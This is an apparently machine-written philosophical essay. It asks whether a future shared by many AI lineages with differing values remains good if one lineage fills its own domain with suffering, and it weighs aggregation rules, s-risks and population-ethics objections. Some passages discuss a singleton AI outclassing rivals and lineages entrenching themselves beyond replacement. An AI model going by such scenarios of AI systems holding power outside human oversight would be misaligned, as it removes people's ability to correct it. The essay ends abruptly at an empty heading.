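# When one AI lineage creates vast suffering in its own domain: judging the value of a diverse future

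## The question and the terms it needs

Writers on the long-term future of advanced AI usually picture either a single system that ends up in charge of everything or a large population of systems with different aims that trade, compete and keep one another in check. Some prefer the second outcome on moral grounds. They argue that because nobody knows for certain which values are best, many systems with different values should share the future, and one of them may find what all the others have missed. But a system that is free to do as it likes in its own region can also fill that region with suffering.

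In the simplest case, ten lineages of AI systems each hold a tenth of the reachable universe. Nine use their shares to support the best possible lives. The tenth fills its region with minds in agony. It doesn't attack or threaten the other nine, they lose nothing, and all the victims live inside the tenth region.

This case raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the ten regions together, as they stand, are better than ten empty ones. People disagree about this, although on almost any moral view the world would be better if the tenth region were empty. The second is whether someone choosing beforehand, without knowing how any of the lines will turn out, should think it worth having many lines with different values if one of them may create vast suffering.

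A judgment about the finished world informs the choice between ten lines and one but doesn't settle it, because the choice also depends on probabilities and on the alternative. Someone may hold that the tenth region outweighs the other nine, making the whole worse than nothing, and still choose ten lines because she thinks a sole ruler of the universe is even more likely to turn out like the tenth. Someone else may think the ten-region world very good but prefer a single ruler whose values he has strong reason to trust.

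### Lineages, domains and s-risks

An *AI lineage* is a line of AI systems and their successors that passes on its values and controls its own resources. In *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni gives the standard reason to expect values to pass down the line. An AI agent judges its plans by its current goals, so it will generally try to ensure that its later versions and any replacements it builds work for the same goals. Under this definition, a trillion copies that share their goals and pool their resources are one lineage, however many machines they run on.

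A lineage's *domain* is the region and resources it controls. In the ten-lineage case the domains stay separate, which is more plausible if they are far apart. DiGiovanni points out that if settlers spread through space before reflecting together on their values, the distances between their civilisations could badly weaken their ability to coordinate on any moral priority. The same distances would presumably make conquest slow and require a lot of resources. *Value diversity* means that many lineages with different final values hold power. Its opposite is a *singleton*, one agent or authority that controls all the resources.

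An *axiology* is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. The differences between axiologies that matter most here are over suffering. On a symmetric view, equal amounts of happiness and suffering cancel out. On a negative-leaning view, suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness, but enough happiness can still outweigh it. On a lexical view, there is some suffering that no amount of happiness can outweigh.

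The last term is *s-risk*, short for suffering risk. DiGiovanni takes the definition from Althaus and Gloor, who in 2016 described s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" can be read in two ways. On the loose reading, it means astronomical in scale, such as more suffering than the Earth has ever held. On the stricter reading, which Althaus and Gloor intended, the suffering must be significant relative to all the suffering we should expect in the future. Agony across a tenth of the reachable universe would easily meet the loose definition. It would also meet the strict one, unless we already expected so much more suffering that one more such domain would add little by comparison.

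Neither reading sets a condition on how much happiness the future contains, so a future can hold nine flourishing domains and an s-risk. Someone who asks only whether civilisation survives and prospers will miss the s-risk. The definition also does not require malice. DiGiovanni divides s-risks into "incidental" ones, which are side effects of large projects, "agential" ones, which come from intentional harm, and "natural" ones, which occur without any agent's intervention. The tenth lineage's s-risk might be agential, if it wants its victims to suffer, or incidental, if it needs a great many minds for its computations and does not care how they feel. The victims are no better off if the harm is incidental, but the two motives may well not be equally likely.

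### Best-shot, weakest-link and summation

Economists have a ready vocabulary for the ways in which a total can depend on its parts. They developed it for public goods, things like flood defences that everyone in a community enjoys whether or not they helped to pay. The usual assumption was that the community gets the sum of what its members put in. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer set two other rules beside this one. Under *weakest-link* the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, and under *best-shot* it gets as much as its largest contributor provides. If the members contribute x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_N, the total X is

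- x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N under summation,
- min(x₁, …, x_N) under weakest-link,
- max(x₁, …, x_N) under best-shot.

Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, calls a rule of this sort a "social composition function".

Individual contributions can combine by summation, weakest link or best shot. Under summation they add up, as in a collection for a colleague's leaving present. Under weakest link the lowest contribution sets the result, as when a convoy can go no faster than its slowest ship. Under best shot the highest sets it, as in the search for a vaccine, where one successful laboratory is enough however many others fail. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three with a city under attack. If the defence depends on the strength of one wall, and that strength depends on the builders' combined effort, the efforts add up. If the wall varies in height,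 its lowest stretch decides. If the city has several walls, the highest may be the only one that matters. Varian adds that many real systems are mixtures.

Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link case with a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a stretch of dyke and the sea comes in over the lowest. Michael Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, found a flaw in the example. An islander can build a dyke around his whole plot, including the side that faces his neighbour. This costs more, because with two owners on a square island he has to build three sides' length of dyke instead of the two needed along the shore. His neighbour can use the dividing wall and still has to build only two. But if the neighbour then neglects his own defences entirely, only the neighbour's land floods.

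The two versions of Anarchia match two kinds of bad lineage. A *destroyer* wipes out value in other domains as well as its own, like the breach that floods the whole island. In *The value of moral diversity*, an essay by the research group Forethought on how many people should hold power over the future, one destroyer is enough to set total value to zero. A *suffering-producing lineage* creates vast suffering inside its own domain but leaves the others unharmed, like a breach when dykes protect the neighbours. Weakest-link therefore describes what physically happens to the other domains only when the bad lineage is a destroyer. Anyone who thinks that a suffering-producing tenth ruins the whole has to derive that conclusion from an axiology and defend it there.

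The suffering-producing lineage can be a worse problem than the destroyer. At worst, a destroyer leaves nothing, which has zero value. A domain full of agony has negative value, and if the agony is bad enough, it can bring the total below what the destroyer would have left.

### The case for many lineages

Decentralists, who want power spread among many AI systems, start from the consequences of a singleton. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in a December 2025 talk published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, calls a future with one dominant system "AI monotheism" and a future with many systems "AI polytheism". In the monotheist story, one system improves itself until it has outclassed every rival. Everything then depends on the values it happens to have, because no other agent is strong enough to check it. Its makers get only one attempt, so they can't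 apply what they learn from a failure to a second system, and at worst the failure brings an s-risk across the whole reachable universe. Among many agents of roughly equal power, by contrast, a single bad set of values does not decide the entire future. The agents can learn to cooperate and to police rule-breakers, and builders who see an early system go wrong can do better with the next.

Hard competition might reduce the values of all these lineages to the same drive for growth, leaving almost no diversity. Millidge takes this worry seriously but doubts that it holds in general. Plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight in a largely uniform ocean, so one would expect a single species to have displaced the rest, but many species coexist. When one species does very well, others gain by specialising against it, and variety increases. Nobody knows whether AI systems would diversify in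 the same way, but the process that the ten-lineage case depends on does have a precedent.

The argument about policing loses most of its force when applied to the tenth lineage. Agents police defectors because defectors cheat or attack them, and the tenth lineage does neither. The other nine would have to make sacrifices for strangers and would gain nothing. Learning from error does not obviously help either. It works when people can replace the faulty attempt, and a lineage that has secured its own domain may be impossible to replace. DiGiovanni uses the term "persistent state" for a condition that the world, once in it, does not leave for a very long time, and a well-defended domain of suffering could be one. The absence of a single point of failure protects the other nine lineages but does not help anyone in the tenth.

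The argument from several attempts is central to the case, and a little arithmetic shows what it assumes. Let N be the number of lineages, p the chance that any given lineage produces great value, and t the chance that it produces vast suffering. Otherwise, it produces little of either. Suppose, for illustration, that p is one in ten and that the lineages' outcomes are independent. A singleton then has a 10% chance of producing great value, while the chance that at least one of ten lineages does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Forethought calls this "shots on goal", and it is a powerful reason to want more lineages if the future is as good as its best domain.

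But suppose t is also one in ten. The same calculation then gives a 65% chance that at least one domain fills with suffering. This risk would dominate a rating of the future based on its worst domain, but wouldn't affect one based on its best.

Real lineages would probably not be independent, since their builders copy one another's methods and may well copy one another's mistakes. This dependence lowers both figures, but it isn't a reason to count only one of them.

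There is good reason to treat the future as best-shot when it comes to discoveries. A vaccine is best-shot because the laboratory that finds it can give the formula to everybody, and if one lineage worked out what is truly worth doing, the others might adopt its answer. Lives don't fit this picture as well, because the minds in the tenth domain get nothing from the joy in the third. So the best-shot picture needs a further step, in which the good lineage's insight spreads or the good lineage comes to hold much more than its original share. If all ten keep to themselves, the best of them is one domain out of ten, and the other nine have to be counted somehow.

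### Weighing the tenth domain

The calculation also needs a quantity k, the number of units of resource devoted to full flourishing that offset one unit devoted to suffering. If k is 4, then four of the nine flourishing domains offset the suffering in the tenth, and five are left over.

This number combines two questions that people tend to argue about separately. One is how much suffering a given amount of matter and energy can produce, compared with the happiness it could have produced. The other is how heavily suffering counts, morally, against an equal amount of happiness. Someone with a symmetric view therefore gets k = 1 only if intense suffering and intense happiness take the same amount of matter and energy to produce. If suffering takes less, her k is higher, although her ethics have not changed. For someone with a lexical view, no finite k is large enough for the worst suffering.

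The judgement has six steps. The first two are enough to answer the question about the finished world, but choosing between one lineage and many requires all six.

1. Decide how value adds up across domains that do not affect one another.
2. Settle on a value for k, or conclude that for some suffering there isn't one.
3. Estimate t, and how much of its domain a suffering-producing lineage would really give over to suffering.
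4. Compare a singleton with larger values of N, first where every lineage keeps an equal share and then where ambitious lineages can buy resources that the others hardly want.
5. Allow for dealings between lineages, which may trade with one another, make threats, or intervene in the tenth domain.
6. Choose a policy while still unsure how much suffering counts.

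## Adding up value across separate domains

On a symmetric view with a k of 1, a fully flourishing domain is worth 1, an empty one 0 and a domain of agony −1. The remaining choice is how to combine the ten domains' values, and that choice alone can move the ten-lineage world from the best score available to the worst.

Here are the scores under four simple rules. The averages assume that every inhabited domain holds the same number of beings.

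| Rule | Nine flourishing, one in agony | Nine flourishing, one empty | One flourishing, nine in agony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear sum | 8 | 9 | −8 |
| Average per being | 0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Best domain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst domain | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The linear sum is 9 − 1 = 8. Ten flourishing domains would give 10, so this world has 80% of the best possible total. Half of the missing 20% comes from the happiness the tenth domain lacks, and half from the agony it contains.

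The best-domain and worst-domain rules apply best-shot and weakest-link aggregation to moral value. Neither score changes when eight more domains go from flourishing to agony, which is hard to accept. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) illustrates the problem with considering only the worst life by comparing two hells. In Hell One, ten innocent people suffer great agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million people suffer just as badly for fifty years minus a day. Judging only by the worst life would make Hell One worse, because each of its victims suffers a day longer, even though Hell Two contains nearly a million times as much suffering.

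The best-domain rule loosely resembles Perfectionism, an early idea of Parfit's. On that view, a change is for the worse if it destroys one of the best things in life, even when it brings a great net benefit. But as Beard and Kaczmarek recount in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, Parfit himself called the view "crazy", partly because it gave too little weight to eliminating suffering. That objection applies much more strongly to the best-domain rule, under which nine domains of agony do not lower the future's value.

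### Separability

Under the linear sum, each domain contributes a fixed amount, whatever the other nine contain. The tenth domain's agony lowers the total by 1 whether the other nine are paradises or deserts. Philosophers call this property *separability*, and none of the other three rules has it.

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define separability for populations. Let X and Y be two possible populations, and let Z be a third that exists either way. An axiology is separable if X and Z together are better than Y and Z together exactly when X is better than Y. In the ten-lineage case, Z is the population of the nine good domains, and X and Y are two populations that the tenth might hold. Someone with a separable axiology can compare X with Y without considering Z.

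Nearly all the separable views that philosophers discuss are also *additive*. They give each being's lifetime welfare w a value f(w) and add up the results:

V = Σ f(w), summed over every being.

Total utilitarians set f(w) = w, so value is the sum of welfare. Critical-level utilitarians subtract a constant, f(w) = w − c, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds c. Prioritarians choose an f that rises less steeply as welfare increases, so a gain to a badly-off being counts for more than the same gain to a well-off one. The linear sum in the table is the total utilitarian version.

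The usual argument for separability is the "Egyptology" objection, which Jeff McMahan first raised in 1981 against average utilitarianism, the view that the best world is the one with the highest average welfare. On this view, a couple deciding whether to have a child should find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because even a happy child would lower the average if the Egyptians were happy enough. This seems absurd. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, argue that distance in space makes other lives just as irrelevant as distance in time. They imagine an ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child. The Egyptians are her contemporaries, but she cannot reach them or know they exist, and their welfare is as irrelevant to her decision as to ours. The same holds for aliens in galaxies too distant for any message to arrive within a human lifetime.

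The ten domains provide a very clear example of mutually irrelevant lives. The victims in the tenth domain have no dealings with the inhabitants of the third, and it is hard to see why the victims' agony should be more or less bad depending on how the third domain is doing.

There are still reasons to resist full separability. Tarsney and colleagues accept that some people care about inequality between those who stand in a morally significant relationship, such as members of one political community or parties to a transaction. For these people, adding a slightly happy person to a much happier community might be a mistake, so it is not absurd to consider how well the others live. But this exception does not apply in the simple case, where the lineages have no such relationship.

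Variety is a more awkward exception to separability for anyone who favours value diversity. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) raises the possibility that diversity of life matters morally, so that a universe of identical, perfectly optimised lives would lose almost all its value. If so, the domains are not separable, because the value of the ninth depends partly on whether it repeats the eighth. This might make a future with many lineages more valuable. But it would not make the tenth domain any better unless variety is good even when it consists of a new kind of agony, which few people would want to say.

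Total utilitarianism also implies what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better. This is a serious objection, but mostly to the theory's view of what should fill a flourishing domain. It leaves open how the value of one domain combines with the value of another.

### What averaging does to the tenth domain

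The average per being in the table, 0.8, matches the linear verdict, but this depends on the assumption that every domain has the same population. Suppose each good domain holds a billion beings with a welfare of 1, and the tenth lineage divides a fixed total of suffering among more or fewer victims. With a billion victims at −1 each, the average over all ten domains is 0.8. With a hundred billion small minds at −0.01 each, it falls to 8/109, or about 0.07. With ten million minds at −100 each, it rises to about 0.89. So the average improves when the lineage concentrates the same suffering in fewer minds, each of which suffers far more.

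Averaging can even make it better to add people whose lives are worse than nothing than to add people whose lives are good, which Greaves's survey *Population axiology* calls the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose now that the nine good domains each hold a billion beings with a welfare of 100. If the tenth holds a hundred million beings at −100, the overall average is about 98. If it instead holds ten billion pleasant lives at 50, the average is about 74, so an average utilitarian has to prefer the domain of agony.

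One fix is to average welfare within each group and then add the averages. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, proposed this for people born in different periods, partly to avoid the Egyptology objection, and restricted it to future lives with positive welfare. If we extend it to all ten domains, including the one with suffering, the total is again 9 − 1 = 8. But for a given average welfare, the tenth domain would subtract the same amount whether it held a hundred victims or a hundred trillion.

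Tarsney and colleagues add an objection that they consider decisive. Suppose one domain holds two beings with welfare 10 and 6, and another holds a single being with welfare 2. The averages are 8 and 2, which add up to 10. Now suppose the being with welfare 6 moves to the poorer domain and everyone becomes worse off by 1. The averages rise to 9 and 3, which add up to 12, so the world counts as better even though every being in it is worse off. They trace the mistake to treating groups as what matters, when the individuals in them are the ones who fare well or badly.

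### Putting a ceiling on value

The linear sum has done better than its simple rivals so far, but it implies an extreme view about scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people, with peace, abundance and hardly any animal suffering, confined to our solar system. On a linear view, a guarantee of this utopia is worth vastly less than a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future across the reachable universe and a 99.999% chance of extinction. Someone could accept that valuation and still refuse the gamble, but many people find the valuation itself wrong.

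The natural response is to make value *bounded*, so that extra happiness adds less and less as the total approaches a ceiling. We then have to decide how to count bad things, and *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), the essay collection that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, gives two ways. Let g be the amount of good things, b the amount of bad things in matching units, and v_b a function that is 0 at zero and flattens out towards a ceiling as the good increases.

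- Joint aggregation: V = v_b(g − b)
- Separate aggregation: V = v_b(g) + v_b(−b)

Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the bound to the difference. Separate aggregation applies the bound to the goods and to the bads separately, then adds the results.

The curve v_b(x) = x / (|x| + 0.1), where x is measured in domains, illustrates the difference. It has a ceiling of 1 and a floor of −1. A tenth of one flourishing domain scores 0.5, and ten flourishing domains score about 0.99.

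The ten-lineage world has g = 9 and b = 1. Joint aggregation gives v_b(8), which is about 0.988, or 99.8% of the best possible score, so the tenth domain hardly matters. Separate aggregation gives v_b(9) + v_b(−1), or 0.989 − 0.909, which is 0.08. Even though the curve treats happiness and suffering exactly alike, the tenth domain cancels about nine-tenths of the value of the other nine. A world with one flourishing domain and nine empty ones would score 0.909, more than eleven times as much as the world with nine flourishing domains and one in agony.

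This gets worse as the ceiling gets lower. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that common-sense utopia around one star already gets at least halfway to the ceiling, because that intuition motivated the bound. They imagine a civilisation that spans all 10²² stars of the reachable universe and puts one part in 10²² of its resources to bad uses. The same share of global wealth, which MacAskill puts at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent. These uses add up to one star system's worth of bad things, so by symmetry they get at least halfway to the floor. The whole future then achieves less than half its potential value, however wonderful the rest of it is. The tenth lineage uses a tenth of everything, which is 10²¹ times the share in the example. On these assumptions, the total good is practically at the ceiling and the total bad is practically at the floor, so the ten-lineage world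 scores almost exactly zero.

Someone who wants a low ceiling and a tolerant verdict is therefore left with joint aggregation. But that verdict may be too tolerant. Under the curve above, a future with six flourishing domains and four in agony would score 0.95. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "near-best" if it achieves more than 90% of the value of the best feasible future, so this one would qualify even though four-tenths of the universe would be in agony.

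Their own objection to joint aggregation is what they call "scale tipping". If goods and bads balance exactly, the total is zero, and with a low ceiling on value, a tiny surplus of good raises the total most of the way to the ceiling. Suppose five domains flourish and five are in agony. On the symmetric view, this world is exactly as good as extinction. Now add one common-sense utopia around one spare star. The net amount of good is one solar system's worth, and the future becomes mostly great, although nothing has changed for anyone in the original ten domains, including the victims. The objection shows that the rule makes a future's value depend on the wrong thing, since a small surplus raises the value enormously and any further surplus adds almost nothing. It doesn't show that the nine-to-one world's score of 99.8% is wrong, because that world is nowhere near the tipping point.

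### Whether badness has a floor

Separate aggregation gave a score near zero, and no lower, because the curve had a floor as well as a ceiling. The first domain of agony lowered the value of the world by 0.91, but with that floor, a second would lower it by only 0.04, even though its victims suffer as much as those in the first.

Parfit called this idea the Limited Suffering Principle and found it much less plausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. He argued that an extra person in extreme agony is always bad, and equally bad however many others there are. He also said that other people's happiness does not change how bad the suffering is in a life not worth living, which applies directly to the tenth domain.

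Moorhouse and MacAskill reject a floor for a different reason. Close to the floor, further suffering makes the world almost no worse, so under separate aggregation someone would have to welcome any amount of it in return for a small quantity of good things. Joint aggregation also has troubling implications. In a world already near the floor, someone might have to accept a coin toss between an arbitrarily large amount of new suffering and just enough happiness to offset the existing suffering. These arguments seem right, and it's hard to think of a reason for a limit on badness other than symmetry with the limit on goodness.

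But separate aggregation becomes far harsher if badness has no lower limit while goodness still has an upper limit. Suppose suffering keeps counting at the curve's initial rate of 10 points per domain. The ten-lineage world then scores 0.99 − 10, or about −9, and by that score an empty universe would be much better.

Parfit imagined an enormous population in which nearly everyone has a superb life, but one person in ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living. If the value of good lives has a limit within any one period and the badness of suffering has none, this population is very good when its members are spread across many centuries, but very bad when the same people live the same lives in one century. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion and could not believe it.

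Replacing the limit for each century with a single limit for all of space and time does not help much. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that adding more groups, each with the same mix of lives as a very good population, could then make the whole very bad. With the numbers used here, a region with a tenth of a domain's worth of happiness and a fiftieth of a domain's worth of suffering scores 0.48 on its own, but ninety such regions together score −0.81.

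Mulgan (2001), in *What's really wrong with the limited quantity view?*, argued that Parfit's case against limiting the value of happiness fails, but replaced it with a more general objection. In later work, Parfit held that every life worth living is good in itself and that the combined goodness of such lives has no upper limit. If neither the value of happiness nor the disvalue of suffering is limited, the obvious way to combine them is a linear sum, with its extreme implications about scale.

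### The whole universe or only our part of it

So far the ceiling has applied to the ten domains alone. If value has a ceiling, though, it more naturally applies to the universe as a whole, which is probably much larger than the part that any lineage from Earth can reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the universe may even be infinite and may well contain vast numbers of other civilisations. All ten domains together would then change the universe's total value only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough stretch, so under joint aggregation the ten-lineage world is again worth about 9 − 1.

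Tarsney and Thomas prove a related result for averages. When the unaffected background population is large enough, average utilitarians rank outcomes as critical-level utilitarians do, with the background's average welfare as the critical level c. Suppose each domain holds the same number of beings, with a welfare of 1 in the nine good domains and −1 in the tenth. If the background average is 0, the total is 8 out of a possible 10. If it is 0.5, each good domain counts for 0.5 and the tenth for −1.5, so the total is 3 out of a possible 5. The result applies here only if the background population is much larger than the whole population of the reachable universe. Tarsney and Thomas think that is plausible, but they are more confident that it is much larger than the present human population.

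Separate aggregation behaves differently in a large universe, because the goods and the bads are on different parts of the curve. Suppose the rest of the universe contains enormous amounts of both, but ten times as much happiness as suffering. The curve used above is then about a hundred times steeper for suffering than for happiness. Each addition counts in proportion to its size, because the curve is nearly straight there, but the sum is 9 − 100. The Egyptology objection applies again, since someone who started out counting happiness and suffering equally now gives suffering a hundred times the weight because of the welfare of aliens no one here can reach.

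She could avoid the problem of the aliens by placing the ceiling on the *difference* that Earth's civilisation makes and ignoring what happens elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill see major problems with this too. One is that she would sometimes have to prefer one gamble to another that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value for the universe and a better chance of reaching some.

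It's also unclear where Earth's civilisation ends. The ten lineages share an origin, but once they have settled regions that have no dealings with one another, each is as remote from the others as an alien civilisation would be. If that remoteness justifies valuing the aliens separately, it also justifies valuing each lineage separately. With a separate ceiling for every domain, the total is 9 × v_b(1) + v_b(−1), which equals 8 × v_b(1). Ten flourishing domains would total 10 × v_b(1), so the future with one suffering domain is again worth 80% as much.

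However, the 80% figure assumes that the other nine lineages achieve the full value of their domains. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the very best uses of resources probably produce far more value per unit than almost any others, so even a universe full of free and happy beings could fall well short of what was possible. If the nine lineages are decent but unambitious, and each achieves only a tenth of its domain's potential value, together they contribute 0.9. A tenth lineage that is fully efficient at producing agony subtracts 1, which makes the linear sum for the whole world −0.1.

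## Views on which enough happiness outweighs the suffering

Most of the totals so far have used a k of 1, so that one domain of agony cancels one flourishing domain. Someone who gives suffering more weight can keep the linear sum and change only that number. If flourishing takes up H domains and suffering takes up S, the value of the world is

V = H − kS.

The symmetric view and every negative-leaning view with a fixed rate belong to one family, because they all fit this formula.

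In the ten-lineage world V is 9 − k, so the total reaches zero at k = 9. If a thousand lineages share the universe equally and only one creates suffering, V is 999 − k, and the total stays positive until k reaches 999. In general, when a share s of all resources goes to suffering and the rest to flourishing, the break-even k is (1 − s)/s.

| k | Nine domains flourishing, one in agony | 999 domains flourishing, one in agony |
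|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 998 |
| 5 | 4 | 994 |
| 9 | 0 | 990 |
| 20 | −11 | 979 |
| 100 | −91 | 899 |
| 999 | −990 | 0 |

Someone with a k of 1 and someone with a k of 5 disagree about how good the ten-lineage world is, but both prefer it to an empty universe. Someone with a k of 20 prefers the empty universe to the ten-lineage world, but agrees with the other two that the thousand-lineage world is better than an empty universe. So a rough idea of k is often enough to decide whether a world is better than nothing, unless k is close to that world's break-even point.

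The break-even k falls from 9 to 0.9 if the nine good lineages achieve only a tenth of their domains' potential.

### Where a high k comes from

It helps to separate the moral and the empirical part of k. Let m be the moral weight of suffering against an equal amount of happiness, and let r be the amount of suffering that a unit of resources can produce, divided by the amount of happiness it can produce. Then

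k = m × r.

Suppose Anna counts suffering and happiness equally but believes that a unit of resources yields nine times as much suffering, because agony can be made more intense than joy or produced with fewer resources. Ben thinks a unit of resources yields the same amount of either, but he gives suffering nine times the weight. Carla puts both m and r at 3. All three have a k of 9 and find the ten-lineage world exactly as good as an empty one. But discovering how to produce intense happiness with fewer resources could completely change Anna's mind, while it wouldn't change the moral weight Ben gives suffering.

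*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* similarly distinguishes a "normative goods-to-bads ratio" from an "expected bads-to-goods ratio". The normative ratio corresponds to m. The expected ratio covers everything empirical, so in the ten-lineage world it is r/9. Their product, mr/9, exceeds 1 exactly when k exceeds 9.

The split assumes that we can tell when an amount of happiness equals an amount of suffering, but neither has a natural unit. One method is to ask someone who has both experiences. If she would regard an hour of one followed by an hour of the other as neutral overall, they are equally intense, and any further weight an observer gives her suffering belongs to m. This works reasonably well for a pleasant walk and a mild headache. It works much less well for torture, because her answer depends on when we ask. During the torture, she might give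 up any amount of later happiness to make it stop, while a year afterwards she might say that a modest amount would make up for it.

Many people find that the worst pain they can imagine is far stronger than the best pleasure. Natural selection may have made us that way, since an animal that could feel perfect bliss at will would stop looking for food. A designed mind need not have this limit, so human experience is weak evidence about r in a technologically mature universe. But the difference may instead lie in the nature of happiness and suffering, in which case no amount of engineering would remove it.

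### Upside-focused and downside-focused views

People who plan for the long-term future often care more about where their efforts would do the most good than about the value of a finished world. They call a moral view *upside-focused* if, given the facts, it mainly recommends making very good futures more likely, and *downside-focused* if it mainly recommends making bad ones less likely.

Priorities depend on the facts as well as the ethics. Suppose a research group can choose between a project with a 10% chance of turning an empty domain into a flourishing one and a project with a 1% chance of emptying a domain that would otherwise hold agony. If the agony is k times as bad as the flourishing is good, the first project has an expected value of 0.1 and the second 0.01k. The group should work on flourishing if k is 5 and on prevention if k is 20. If the chance of successful prevention rose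 to 15%, even a k of 1 would favour prevention. A symmetric view can therefore be downside-focused when the situation is grim enough or prevention is tractable enough.

This makes the labels useful for choosing projects but rather misleading about the ten-lineage world. A woman with a k of 20 and a man who thinks happiness never makes up for agony might both be downside-focused and work together for years. Yet she values the thousand-lineage universe at 979, while he thinks it should never exist. Her view on the value of whole worlds is much closer to that of an upside-focused colleague with a k of 5.

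### The symmetric position at its plainest

In online discussions of s-risks, defenders of the symmetric view sometimes argue that 10³⁰ suffering people matter little beside 10⁴⁰ flourishing ones. The suffering population is more than a hundred billion billion times the number of people alive today. But there are ten billion flourishing people for each person who suffers, so if the lives are equally intense, k would have to exceed ten billion for the world to be worse than nothing.

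The victims "matter little" here only in the sense that their suffering is a small share of the total. On a symmetric view, each victim still counts as much as each happy person, and rescuing all 10³⁰ from agony would be one of the greatest achievements imaginable. But on this view their agony is not enough to make it better that the 10⁴⁰ happy people had never lived. Rejecting that conclusion has a drawback too, because someone whose k is above ten billion has to prefer an empty universe to one in which nearly everybody has a superb life and the chance of being a victim is far smaller than the chance of being struck by lightning this year.

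The argument is strong because the ratio is so large, but in the ten-lineage world the margin is only 9. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering symmetrically and is comfortable with one victim in ten billion should be much less comfortable with one domain in ten, since ordinary mistakes about r could reverse the verdict.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

All these views face an objection that Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. This is the conclusion that, for any population of equally excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, some population made up of those terrible lives and lives barely worth living is better than the excellent population.

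Total utilitarianism ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's welfare, so enough lives that are only just good can outweigh any suffering, however severe or widespread. Suppose population A has ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each, for a total of one trillion. Population B has a billion people at −100, for a total of minus 100 billion. Population C has eleven trillion people at 0.1, whose lives are only just good, for a total of 1.1 trillion. B and C together have the same total welfare as A, so adding one more person to C makes the world that contains B and C better than A.

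Arrhenius suggests that someone could accept the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion and reject this one by giving more moral weight to suffering. But a finite, fixed weight isn't enough to avoid this one. With an m of 10, the suffering in B counts as minus one trillion and C needs a little over 20 trillion people. With an m of 1,000, C needs a little over 1,010 trillion. Raising m increases the number of people needed, but the number stays finite.

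The same thing can happen with domains. Suppose barely good lives take so few resources that a domain full of them contains twice as much total welfare as a domain of excellent lives. An excellent domain then counts as 1, a barely happy one as 2 and a tormented one as −k. Ten excellent domains total 10, while nine barely happy domains and a tormented one total 18 − k. A symmetric thinker with a k of 1 therefore prefers the universe with the torment, by 17 to 10, and someone with a k of 10 prefers the excellent universe, by 10 to 8. But with thirteen domains, even the person with a k of 10 has to prefer the universe with the torment, by 14 to 13. For any finite k, that universe has the higher total once there are more than k + 2 domains.

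Defenders of these views can reply that nobody can picture eleven trillion lives, so our sense that C is too slight to make up for B may come from failing to grasp C's size. This is fair, but nobody can picture a billion people in torment either, and it is hard to know which failure distorts the comparison more.

A stronger reply is that every alternative has its own unacceptable result. Arrhenius proves that no theory of population value can satisfy all of these conditions, each of which he finds compelling:

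- If everyone in one population is equally well off, and better off than everyone in another population of the same size, the first population is better.
- Beyond some number of people, a slight gain to one person cannot justify reducing all of them from excellent lives to barely good ones.
- Making one person slightly worse off is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to the same level.
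- There are some bad lives such that adding them is never better than adding happy people, however many happy people there are.
- There are some excellent lives and some terrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of barely good lives.

Total utilitarianism breaks the last condition, which is a slightly stronger version of avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who keeps that condition has to give up another. The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) lists two other ways to respond to such theorems: being sceptical about this part of ethics, or trying to explain away the theorems' significance. It says that none of the choices is easy.

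Some popular ways to avoid this conclusion have bad implications. With a critical level of 1, every life in C counts as −0.9, so no number of them can make up for B. But adding a billion people in agony is then better than adding 113 billion people whose lives are slightly good. Variable-value views, on which an extra good life adds less when many people already exist, also have bad implications. In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, Spears and Stefánsson (2021) combined such views with some very weak assumptions about adding good lives and plausible ones about the size and welfare of the world's population over time. They derived conclusions that should seem repugnant to anyone who rejects total utilitarianism because of the Repugnant Conclusion.

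I think the most useful reply for the ten-lineage case starts by separating two claims inside the objection.

The ordinary Repugnant Conclusion is a separate claim from the view that enough barely good lives make up for agony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out a serious argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. The argument starts with an excellent population and adds some people whose lives are good but less so. If this makes the world no worse, and a population of the enlarged size with more equality and higher average welfare is better still, then that larger population is better than the original. Repeating these steps leads to the conclusion that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than the original.

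None of the steps adds anybody in agony, so the argument doesn't support the claim about compensation. Someone could hold that only excellent lives make up for agony and still welcome the ten-lineage world if her k is below 9, because its nine good domains are full of excellent lives. But she can no longer measure all happiness on one scale, and she has to say where between a welfare of 100 and a welfare of 0.1 lives stop making up for agony.

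### When the exchange rate is imprecise

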